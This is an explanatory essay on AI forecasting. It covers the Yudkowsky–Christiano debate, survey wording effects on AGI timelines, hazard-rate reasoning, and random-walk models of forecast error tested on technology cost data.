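# Why near-term AI milestones can be hard to predict while long-term forecasts stay confident

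## The dispute over near-term and long-term AI forecasts

The same person often makes both guesses about next year's artificial intelligence (AI) products and claims about the fate of humanity, with very different degrees of confidence. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, discussed Codex, an OpenAI system that writes computer code. He said that Codex might stagnate for five years or might leap ahead within two and spread to programmers everywhere, and that he had no right to be very surprised either way. Earlier the same day, he had written in capital letters that everyone still dies, however the intermediate steps went.

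Confidence about AI's long-term future alongside uncertainty about near-term milestones seems backwards to critics, since forecasts usually get worse with distance. Defenders consider it ordinary, because we can know that July in Paris will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain there three weeks from now. The two sides disagree about whether AI is similarly easier to predict over the long term.

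The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the date it concerns, so a forecast made in 2021 about Codex in 2023 has a horizon of two years. Short-horizon AI forecasts usually concern benchmarks or milestones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. A milestone is a defined achievement by AI, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

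Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and few long-range forecasts have them. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. An endpoint forecast predicts an outcome without giving a date or describing a route to it, such as "AI will eventually surpass us at everything."

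### The 2017 panel question

The dispute in its present form goes back to a question Yudkowsky asked from the audience at a 2017 conference. Most members of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, was very far off, while two panelists stayed quiet. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years.

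He recalled that there was silence before two panelists answered, much less confidently than the panel had spoken about AGI. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was Winograd schemas, a benchmark of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people interpret using common sense. Systems scored between 50 and 60% at the time, and the panelist felt sure that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later, an unexpected advance raised scores to as high as 70%. The forecast had not failed, but scores were much closer to 80% with a year still left.

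Yudkowsky argued that predicting what AI will still be unable to do in ten years requires anticipating 120 months of research. Anticipating 24 months should be easier, so he expected anyone with a working model of the field to have some examples ready of what AI could not do within two years. The panel had none ready, and he concluded that confidence in a distant AGI did not come from a model. He thought it came from how hard the researchers found their current work and from a wish to damp down hype.

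Yudkowsky supported this with two historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky used these examples to argue that people say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, whether it is fifty years away or two. The examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how often experts make this mistake.

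The argument from silence has a gap. A panelist might know that present AI lacks something essential to general intelligence but not know whether emptying a dishwasher requires it. Hesitation about the dishwasher would then be weak evidence of how well the panelist understands AGI. But a panelist who argues this has to say what is missing and why it will take decades to find, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could know this until the problem of building AGI was nearly solved.

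Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive within five years may also have no answer when asked to name the most impressive thing AI will definitely do in the next two. Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought that talk of near-term AGI mostly lacked a model too, and that people can rarely forecast the timing of a big development with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

A survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues gives some support to this distrust of dates. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered almost the same question about every task and gave 44 years. One possible explanation is that the first group had just estimated dates for several individual occupations and felt they had to give a later date for the last one.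 Even so, an estimate that changes by 77 years depending on the questionnaire's design does not reflect a firm view of the field.

Yudkowsky's challenge applied only to claims about when developments will happen. He held that people can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a big development, whenever it happens. Much of the later argument is about whether it is fair to exempt claims about consequences.

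### The 2021 exchange

Four years later, Yudkowsky himself faced demands for near-term predictions from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually. By his test, as Scott Alexander describes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gradual change means that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expected modest economic effects and then an abrupt end to the world. He also kept saying that events surprised people who reasoned like Christiano, and gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat a world-class player in 2016. Christiano denied having been surprised and asked for predictions he could bet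 against.

Part of the dispute was about whether trends can be used to predict progress or only look smooth in hindsight. In a conversation that September with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano pointed out that Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year from 1980 to 2015. By that trend, AlphaGo beat the best humans only slightly early. Yudkowsky suspected that the measure had been chosen in hindsight, since anyone who searches the past for long enough will find one that makes events look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, which addresses the suspicion about when he chose the measure. It does less to show that the trend was accurate, because by Christiano's own best guess DeepMind's later and stronger Go system came about ten years ahead of it.

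Yudkowsky was confident about a later stage. He compared AI to something climbing through turbulent air, hard to track on the way up and steadier once it leaves the atmosphere. He said there might or might not be a period of three months or two years with "strange half-genius systems running around", but that things get more predictable in the terminal phase. He said he expected AGI to differ from coal, nuclear weapons and everything else people have built. Christiano agreed that this was central to their dispute, but objected: "it doesn't seem like you have any short-term predictions about AI being different."

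Christiano saw no such break between his own near-term and long-term forecasts. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky compared methods. Christiano used trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. He looked at how well something worked now and how fast it was improving, and he meant to do the same for AI that transforms the world. Yudkowsky said that on his worldview the future is mostly not very predictable, "with a few rare exceptions". Christiano expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky on practically any category of question, and he gave numbers on request, such as a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024.

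He also argued that a long-term view of AI should imply near-term forecasts. If a new idea from an unexpected source is likely to overturn the leading approach to transformative AI, and such AI resembles machine translation, then an outsider should also have a fair chance of overturning Google's work on translation. Yudkowsky should then put a probability on that happening. If such AI does not resemble translation, Yudkowsky should name a field that it does resemble, so that the two of them could make forecasts about that field. Yudkowsky replied that he was not sure the disagreement lay there.

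Yudkowsky did cite one recent case. EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from very little play, seemed to him to contradict Christiano's picture of steady progress. Christiano could believe that it was a fourfold gain in one year. But few people had worked on that benchmark, he would have given such a jump perhaps a 10% chance or more, and he thought isolated events like this were only weak evidence against a view. This frustrated Yudkowsky, who said that whenever he tried to point to an event, he heard that the current world was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. His complaint was fair, because Christiano's firmest claims concerned crowded fields with a great deal of money in them, and Christiano thought that even language modeling in 2021 was nowhere near crowded enough.

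A batch of questions with the odds fixed beforehand would have settled more. In a comment, Christiano sketched a batch of five possible surprises, each of which Yudkowsky rates at 20% and Christiano at 5%. If the five are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁵, or 77%, on Christiano's numbers and 0.8⁵, or 33%, on Yudkowsky's. That outcome would therefore be about 2.4 times as probable if Christiano's numbers were right, which is modest evidence from five questions. The test also requires Yudkowsky to be willing to state the 20%.

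The two men found few such questions. Alexander thought this was because one expected steady growth and the other expected steady growth followed by sudden death, and those worlds "look the same until you are dead". They discussed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a possible sign, and eventually found a small bet because they gave different odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

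Christiano said he could accept a disagreement that made no difference to anything observable beforehand, and he did not infer that a view without near-term predictions must be false. But in that case, he thought Yudkowsky should stop claiming credit for good predictions and accusing others of bad ones. This complaint is about people's forecasting records, and Yudkowsky could concede all of it without giving up his conclusion about where AI leads.

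### Journey and destination

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, later made a harsher version of the complaint on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. He wrote that he was frustrated at how rarely people bet or give numbers on existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He gave Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet as an example.

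Another commenter called this unfair, writing that the journey is a lot harder to predict than the destination, much as physicists can show that a probe will one day reach the Moon without showing when. Yudkowsky had never claimed to be able to predict progress year by year. If he had thought he could, he would have published such forecasts in 2010, 2015 and 2020 to prove it.

The same commenter described a test that Yudkowsky had repeatedly offered. Christiano would list many concrete predictions typical of smooth progress, and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole. The test is sound in principle, because someone who finds the future hard to predict doesn't need a rival forecast for any single item. They only need to expect more misses than the list's author does. If Christiano gave 90% to each of twenty items, he would expect two misses, and Yudkowsky could bet on five.

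Turner was unmoved. As he read the offer, Christiano would stick his neck out while Yudkowsky judged the results against a standard in his own head. A formal version would have pleased him somewhat more, with written rules for deciding each question and a Brier score for both men. (A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0.)

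Turner's main objection was that Yudkowsky's view implies either nothing about the near term beyond what everyone already expects, or only things about predictability itself, which are hard to bet on. In both cases, Turner argued, the view fails to constrain what Yudkowsky expects to see from one moment to the next. Turner contrasted this with his own belief in shard theory, an account of how learning systems come to have values. One result had made him stop believing the theory immediately, until he realized that he had flipped the data.

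If Turner is right, recent events have given Yudkowsky's view little support. The view still has content, since "Superhuman AI will kill everyone" rules out a great deal, including every future in which people live safely alongside such systems. But Christiano remarked in 2021 that a bet on this outcome could not resolve in Yudkowsky's favor until the end of days. Until then, the claim rests on the argument for it, and near-term events can test that argument only where it relies on something that can be observed in the near term.

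That leaves three possible answers to the puzzle. Perhaps failure at short horizons undermines long-term confidence, because anyone who understands AI too poorly to forecast two years ahead can't forecast twenty either. The 2017 panel question rested on a similar assumption about dates, and Turner comes close to extending it to outcomes. Perhaps near-term failure is irrelevant, because the outcome does not depend on the order or timing of the steps leading to it. Or perhaps its relevance depends on what the two forecasts share. Christiano bases both of his on the same kind of trend, so repeated wrong predictions about translation or programming would also weaken his long-term forecast. Yudkowsky bases his endpoint forecast on an argument about what very capable systems would do, so a wrong prediction about Codex would weaken it only if both relied on the same assumption.

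## Stating both forecasts so they can be compared

Yudkowsky's two statements from September 2021 were different kinds of claims. The one about Codex covered the next two to five years, while the one about everyone dying had no date. He was unsure of the first and sure of the second, which is consistent but makes them hard to compare. There are at least six kinds of claims about the future of AI, and some get easier to forecast over a longer horizon while others get harder.

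### Six kinds of claim

The simplest kind of forecast is about direction, meaning whether a quantity will be higher or lower on a later date than it is now. An example is "The task time horizon will be longer at the end of 2030 than it is today." The evaluation organization METR uses the task time horizon to measure AI ability. It is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that AI completes with a given success rate, such as 80%, and it is unrelated to the forecast horizon. When a quantity has a strong trend, its direction is easier to predict over longer periods, because a setback can cancel a month of growth but rarely cancels five years of it. Without a trend, predicting the direction stays close to a coin toss.

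A forecast of the level at a given date has to include a number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents surveyed in April and May estimated the longest 80% task time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of that year. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that experts expected by December had happened within 18 days. Levels are harder to forecast further ahead because errors have more time to build up.

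Forecasters can also choose a level and estimate when AI will reach it. The median expert on the same panel gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Distant thresholds are harder to date because the same disagreement about speed leads to a larger disagreement about dates. Starting from 1.5 hours, AI would reach eight hours in 1.2 years if the length doubled every six months, and in 2.4 years if it doubled every twelve. For tasks as long as a working month (about 167 hours), the same rates give 3.4 and 6.8 years.

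A fourth kind of claim is that an event will happen by a certain date. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Extending the deadline to 2050 could only make this more likely. Forecasters can therefore be more confident that an event will happen when the deadline is later.

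Forecasts of which of two events will come first don't need dates. Christiano's test for gradual change, for example, is whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling. Some orders are almost certain, such as a company building a system before anyone can use it. Others are less certain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, think that AI may become dangerous in fields such as hacking and biology before it counts as AGI. Orders that depend on today's priorities are harder to predict further ahead, because those priorities have longer to change, but distance matters little when one event requires the other.

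The last kind is the endpoint forecast, such as Yudkowsky's claim that everyone dies. It leaves out the date, which makes it easier to get right. Delay can't refute it, so a longer wait doesn't make it harder. But if the forecast is false, it may never be possible to show that.

A fair test of whether someone is oddly confident about the distant future compares forecasts that differ only in their dates, such as "AI will be able to do every job by 2027" and "AI will be able to do every job by 2056." A guess about next year's benchmark score and a forecast of where AI will eventually end up differ in both date and kind of claim, so a difference in confidence between them may come from the kind of claim rather than the date.

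### Why a longer window raises confidence

A low chance that an event happens within a year can imply a high chance that it happens within a few decades. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate for some AI milestone stays at 5%. The chance that it does not happen within one year is 0.95, and the chance that it does not happen within thirty is 0.95³⁰, or 21.5%. That leaves a 78.5% chance that it happens within thirty years. In general, with a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

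Someone who accepts these numbers will say both "almost certainly not next year" and "probably within thirty years" based on a single estimate. All of the added confidence comes from the wider window. They don't know any more about the 2050s than about 2027, and they still can't say which year it will happen.

Geologists publish forecasts of this form. In *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016), the US Geological Survey (USGS) gave a 72% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2043. That would be about 4.2% a year if the hazard were steady, but it rises somewhat as stress builds up along the faults between earthquakes. In September 2026, USGS recalculated the probability for the next thirty years and got 74%, as White (2026) reported in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*. The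 seismologist Lucy Jones told White, "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow," which is consistent with the 74% forecast.

The threshold matters as much as the window. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites a USGS probability of 98% for an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or greater in the Bay Area in the period to 2043. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur* lists 51% for magnitude 7 and 20% for magnitude 7.5. "There will be a big earthquake in the Bay Area within thirty years" is therefore almost certain if "big" means magnitude 6, but fairly unlikely if it means 7.5. Claims about "powerful AI" have the same problem, and AI has no agreed scale that would make the threshold clear.

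USGS's long record of such forecasts shows how slowly they can be checked. *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) gave a 70% chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 before 2030. None had occurred by September 2026. If the forecast was right and the hazard were steady, there was about a one-in-three chance of going that long without one, so the forecast could easily have been sound. USGS later revised its estimate, and *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) gave 62% for the period before 2032. Converted to steady yearly rates, all the estimates from 1999 to 2026 lie between about 3.2% and 4.4%.

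That range is narrow, and it is based on mapped faults that have ruptured before. There is no record of past AGI arrivals from which to calculate a rate. A forecaster who puts the yearly chance at 5% is relying on judgment, and may reasonably think the true rate could be far higher or zero.

Uncertainty about the rate greatly changes the long-term forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that current methods can never produce the milestone, which means a rate of 0%, and a 50% chance that the rate is 10% a year. The forecast for the first year is half of 10%, or 5%, as before. Over thirty years, a 10% rate gives a 95.8% chance, so the forecast is half of that, or 48%.

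| Years from now | Steady 5% a year | Even odds of 0% or 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The second forecaster's numbers rise more slowly because each quiet year is evidence that the rate is zero. After ten quiet years, the chance that the rate is 10% has fallen from 50% to about 26%, so the forecast for the eleventh year is 2.6%, compared with the first forecaster's 5%.

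Two people can therefore give the same forecast for next year and differ by 30 percentage points over the next 30 years. Scoring their forecasts for next year could not show which of them was right about the longer period. The second forecaster never goes above 50%, however long the window, because they give the milestone only a 50% chance of being reachable. Anyone who is 95% sure that it will eventually happen must give no more than a 5% chance that it is out of reach. Good short-range forecasts don't justify that confidence, so it needs a separate argument.

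Forecasters who disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also cautioned that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to wider effects on society. People who disagree about that can give the same benchmark forecasts and expect AGI decades apart.

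### How wording moves the dates

Some disagreements about AI's future disappear once each side defines its terms. Sarma and colleagues at RAND separate three stages: a system with some ability exists, people use it widely, and society measurably changes. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The RAND team also found that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information.

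Vague wording can also create unjustified confidence. "AI will transform the economy" could mean a modest rise in productivity or the end of paid work. A forecaster who doesn't define "transform" can feel sure of the claim and later count almost any outcome as a success.

The 352 researchers in Grace's earlier survey gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks, and a larger survey found the gap again. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They again asked some respondents about tasks, using the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more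 cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. In the 2022 wave, the 50% dates were also more than sixty years apart.

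Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Having to think about individual occupations first is one of several possible causes. Another is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. That last mistake is easy to make, and even Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

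A second change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. The forecast probability of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and after 34 years in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

Readers then saw mostly the earlier date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski looked at academic works that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Pooling both questions, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that, on the occupations question, one cluster of respondents gave probabilities near 0% for the late twenty-first century and another gave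 probabilities near 100%, so an average date describes neither group.

These are researchers' views from 2023, and the field has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, mentions a 2024 wave with results "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a different panel and definition. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

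The institute's headline date for that event, 2050, is the median year if AGI arrives this century. Omitting that condition makes the experts sound surer than they were. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians of two separate questions as if one person had given both.

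Forecasts can also use the same label for different things. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, describes another survey in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's median date for HLMI is 2030, but HLMI there means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Grace and colleagues' definition also covers physical tasks, such as wiring a house, so 2030 and 2047 are partly forecasts of different milestones.

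Even a plain percentage can mislead. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, *Introducing LEAP* presented 23% as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the share of panelists that experts expected to choose that scenario, and the institute corrected the description. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario and still think rapid progress very unlikely. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about the error, also describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they replied with odds of one in some number and saw examples of other unlikely events. Few of those respondents can have had a settled probability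 in mind before they were asked.

### One year or a range

Adamczewski advises giving at least two points on the curve, never just the median year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range, and that most forecasters have wide ranges themselves when they write them out. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

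A single year can't convey a forecast that spreads over a wide range of dates. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who in early 2026 thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive work, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he put about 10% on dates more than 25 years away. Most people who hear "2030" will take it to mean within a year or so of 2030, and will think the forecaster was wrong if it hasn't happened by 2031.

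The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Even these forecasters, among those who expect AGI soonest, leave a large chance that it comes later.

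Some people who work on AI risk object that a wide range is a poor guide to action and think most effort should go toward the early part of it. If AI transforms the world within a few years, fewer people will have prepared, and the companies and governments that matter will mostly be the ones in place today, so it is easier to see what work would be useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, and a piece of work does five times as much good if it does. The early scenarios then contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the work's expected value, and the later ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it would be sensible to plan mainly for the early scenarios even though they are less likely.

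The conclusion depends on the multiplier, which is a guess. With a multiplier of three, the early scenarios contribute 0.6 and the later ones matter more. Some work, such as starting a research field or writing a book, is also more valuable if AI arrives later, because it takes years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and now thinks he was too quick to rule out writing another book. He agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival than they would based on the probabilities alone. But he worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it.

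People can plan for a major AI milestone in 2028 while thinking it probably won't happen that year. Outsiders who see only the plan may mistake it for a forecast, so planners have to state the probability separately from their reasons for acting on it.

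## Calculating how forecast error grows with time

A forecaster can be very unsure whether a quantity will rise next year, almost sure that it will be higher in 25 years, and still expect a much larger error in the 25-year forecast than in the one-year forecast. The simplest model with all three features is a random walk with drift. Drift is the quantity's average yearly change, and volatility is the typical size of its random yearly departures from that average.

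### A random walk with drift

Technologies tend to improve by percentages, so forecasters usually work with the logarithm of a quantity. On the natural logarithm scale, adding 0.69 doubles the quantity and adding 2.3 multiplies it by ten. Suppose the drift is 0.1 a year and the volatility is 0.3. The quantity then typically grows by about 10.5% a year, but an ordinary random shock multiplies or divides it by 1.35, so in many years the quantity falls.

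Each year's change is the drift plus a new shock, so the total change after *T* years is *T* times the drift plus the sum of *T* shocks. The drift contributes 0.1 after one year and 2.5 after 25. The shocks partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. If the shocks are independent, their variances add (variance is the square of the typical size), so the variance of the sum is 0.3² × *T*. The typical size of the sum is therefore 0.3 × √*T*, which is 0.3 after one year and 1.5 after 25.

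The chance that the quantity ends above today's value depends on the ratio of its expected rise to the typical forecast error. This ratio is one third after one year and 1.67 after 25 years. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the chance is 63% after one year and 95% after 25. The ratio after *T* years is (drift ÷ volatility) × √*T*, so it keeps growing with time.

Meanwhile, the absolute error has become five times larger. The middle forecast for year 25 is a twelvefold rise, but one typical error either side of it gives a range from 2.7-fold to 55-fold. A forecaster who is 95% sure of some rise gives only a 55% chance of a rise of at least tenfold. In this model, forecasts of the level get worse with distance, as critics say, but some defenders are also right that certain forecasts get better, because forecasts of the direction do.

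### When the drift is uncertain

So far the forecaster has known the drift exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from past data, and any mistake repeats every year. If the drift is really 0.05 and the forecaster thinks it is 0.1, the forecast is too high by 0.05 after one year and by 1.25 after 25.

With *m* years of past changes, the natural estimate of the drift is their average. Its typical error is the volatility divided by √*m*. Over *T* years that error grows to *T* times its original size, so it adds volatility² × *T*²/*m* to the variance. The future shocks add volatility² × *T*, as before. The total is

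error variance = volatility² × (*T* + *T*²/*m*).

Future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the error variance when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift contributes more. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that this uncertainty makes the error variance grow with the square of the horizon instead of in proportion to it.

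The table compares a known drift of 0.1 with one estimated at 0.1 from ten years of data. The volatility is 0.3 in both cases.

| Years ahead | Expected rise | Typical error, known drift | Chance of a rise | Typical error, estimated drift | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 63% | 0.31 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 77% | 0.82 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 85% | 1.34 | 77% |
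| 25 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 95% | 2.81 | 81% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.00 | over 99.9% | 9.95 | 84% |

At one year the two forecasters are almost equally confident. At 25 years, one is 95% sure of the direction and the other 81%, and the second can never pass about 85% however far ahead they look. The typical error of the second forecaster's drift estimate is 0.3/√10, or 0.095, which is nearly as large as the estimate itself. With only ten years of data, they face about a 15% chance that the true drift is zero or negative. At long horizons the shocks hardly affect the direction, so the forecast depends mainly on whether the drift is positive, and looking further ahead doesn't make that more certain.

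A longer record improves the forecast if the drift has stayed the same. Forty years of data would raise the 25-year figure to 90% and the ceiling to 98%. Measuring more often over the same ten years would not help in this model, because the drift is estimated from the average change, which depends only on the first and last values. It would, however, improve the estimate of the volatility.

A forecaster who has a ten-year record like this one and claims 99% confidence about the distant future must therefore know something about the drift that isn't in the record. They may have a good theory of what causes the drift, or have seen similar quantities behave the same way. They then have to justify that knowledge with something other than the length of the forecast horizon.

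### Farmer and Lafond's test

Real technologies might not follow this formula. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested it on the costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, chemicals, beer and milk. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, leaving 53.

The remaining technologies improved at very different speeds. Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 a year and a volatility of 0.24, solar modules had −0.10 and 0.15, and milk had about 0.02 for both. Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. The fitted line implies a volatility of about 0.1 for a technology with a drift of −0.1, which is lower than the 0.3 in the example above. At a volatility of 0.1, even the forecaster with ten years of data would be 99% sure of the direction after ten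 years. But Farmer and Lafond selected technologies with clear trends, so their sample makes trends look more reliable than they usually are.

They tested the method by making forecasts from each possible past date, using only the six most recent years of costs at that date, which give five yearly changes. They forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors from different technologies, such as milk and transistors.

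With *m* = 5, the formula implies that the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year. If the drift were known instead of estimated, the ratio would be about 4.5. The real squared errors grew roughly as *T* + *T*²/*m*, so the *T*²/*m* term, which comes from estimating the drift, was needed. They were also larger at every horizon than independent shocks would produce, on average by a factor of about two.

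Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlated noise. In their corrected model, part of one year's shock carries over into the next year's change, so good years tend to follow good years and the shocks cancel out less. They set the carry-over at 0.63 because that value best matched the errors. At long horizons, this multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + 0.63)²/(1 + 0.63²), or 1.9, and increases typical errors by about 38%. In the earlier example, this would lower the 25-year chance of a rise from 81% to about 74%, and the ceiling from 85% to 78%.

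A single fitted value for the carry-over, 0.63, brought the model close to the data at nearly all 20 horizons, which was far from guaranteed. But when Farmer and Lafond measured the carry-over directly in each technology, the average was 0.25. With that value, the model predicted errors that were too small, and their tests rejected 0.25. The series were too short to measure the carry-over well, so 0.63 may partly compensate for other faults in the model. Farmer and Lafond could not say whether the model was correctly specified.

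Longer records reduced forecast errors by about as much as expected if drift and volatility stay constant. The best results came from the longest record examined closely, which had 16 yearly changes. At long horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, but this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there were fewer technologies to test beyond that.

Their forecast for solar modules gave much more certainty about the direction of the price than about its level. Using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they estimated about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. The same parameters put the middle forecast at about $0.15, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13, so the top of the range is more than fifty times the bottom.

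### Later tests and what the formula omits

Forecasters can also predict costs from production, using the rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to this rule and tested it on 51 technologies. When production grows steadily, the error variance reduces to the same *T* + *T*²/*m*. The forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time alone, even though they used the true figures for future production, which would not be available in practice. In most industries, cumulative production had grown so smoothly that it provided little more information than the date.

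*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the production-based method to energy. They write that the costs of steadily improving technologies are predictable even if the specific innovations behind them are not. This is a testable version of the defenders' claim about journeys and destinations. Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections of solar costs from large energy-economy models. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. A forecast made in 2010 by extrapolating the relation between production and cost was far more accurate.

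That success applies to a select group of technologies. Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority. Someone who picks a technology for its impressive past trend cannot assume that the trend will continue as reliably as it did for the technologies that kept improving.

The formula also covers only part of what can go wrong. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in forecasts of this kind:

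- random shocks
- errors in the estimated parameters
- uncertainty about settings such as how many past values the model uses
- doubt about whether the model was right for the past
- doubt about whether it will stay right

The expression *T* + *T*²/*m* accounts for the first two. Farmer and Lafond's backtest partly covers the others, because some of the technologies changed course and the data include the resulting errors. It can't cover a kind of change that none of the 53 technologies went through.

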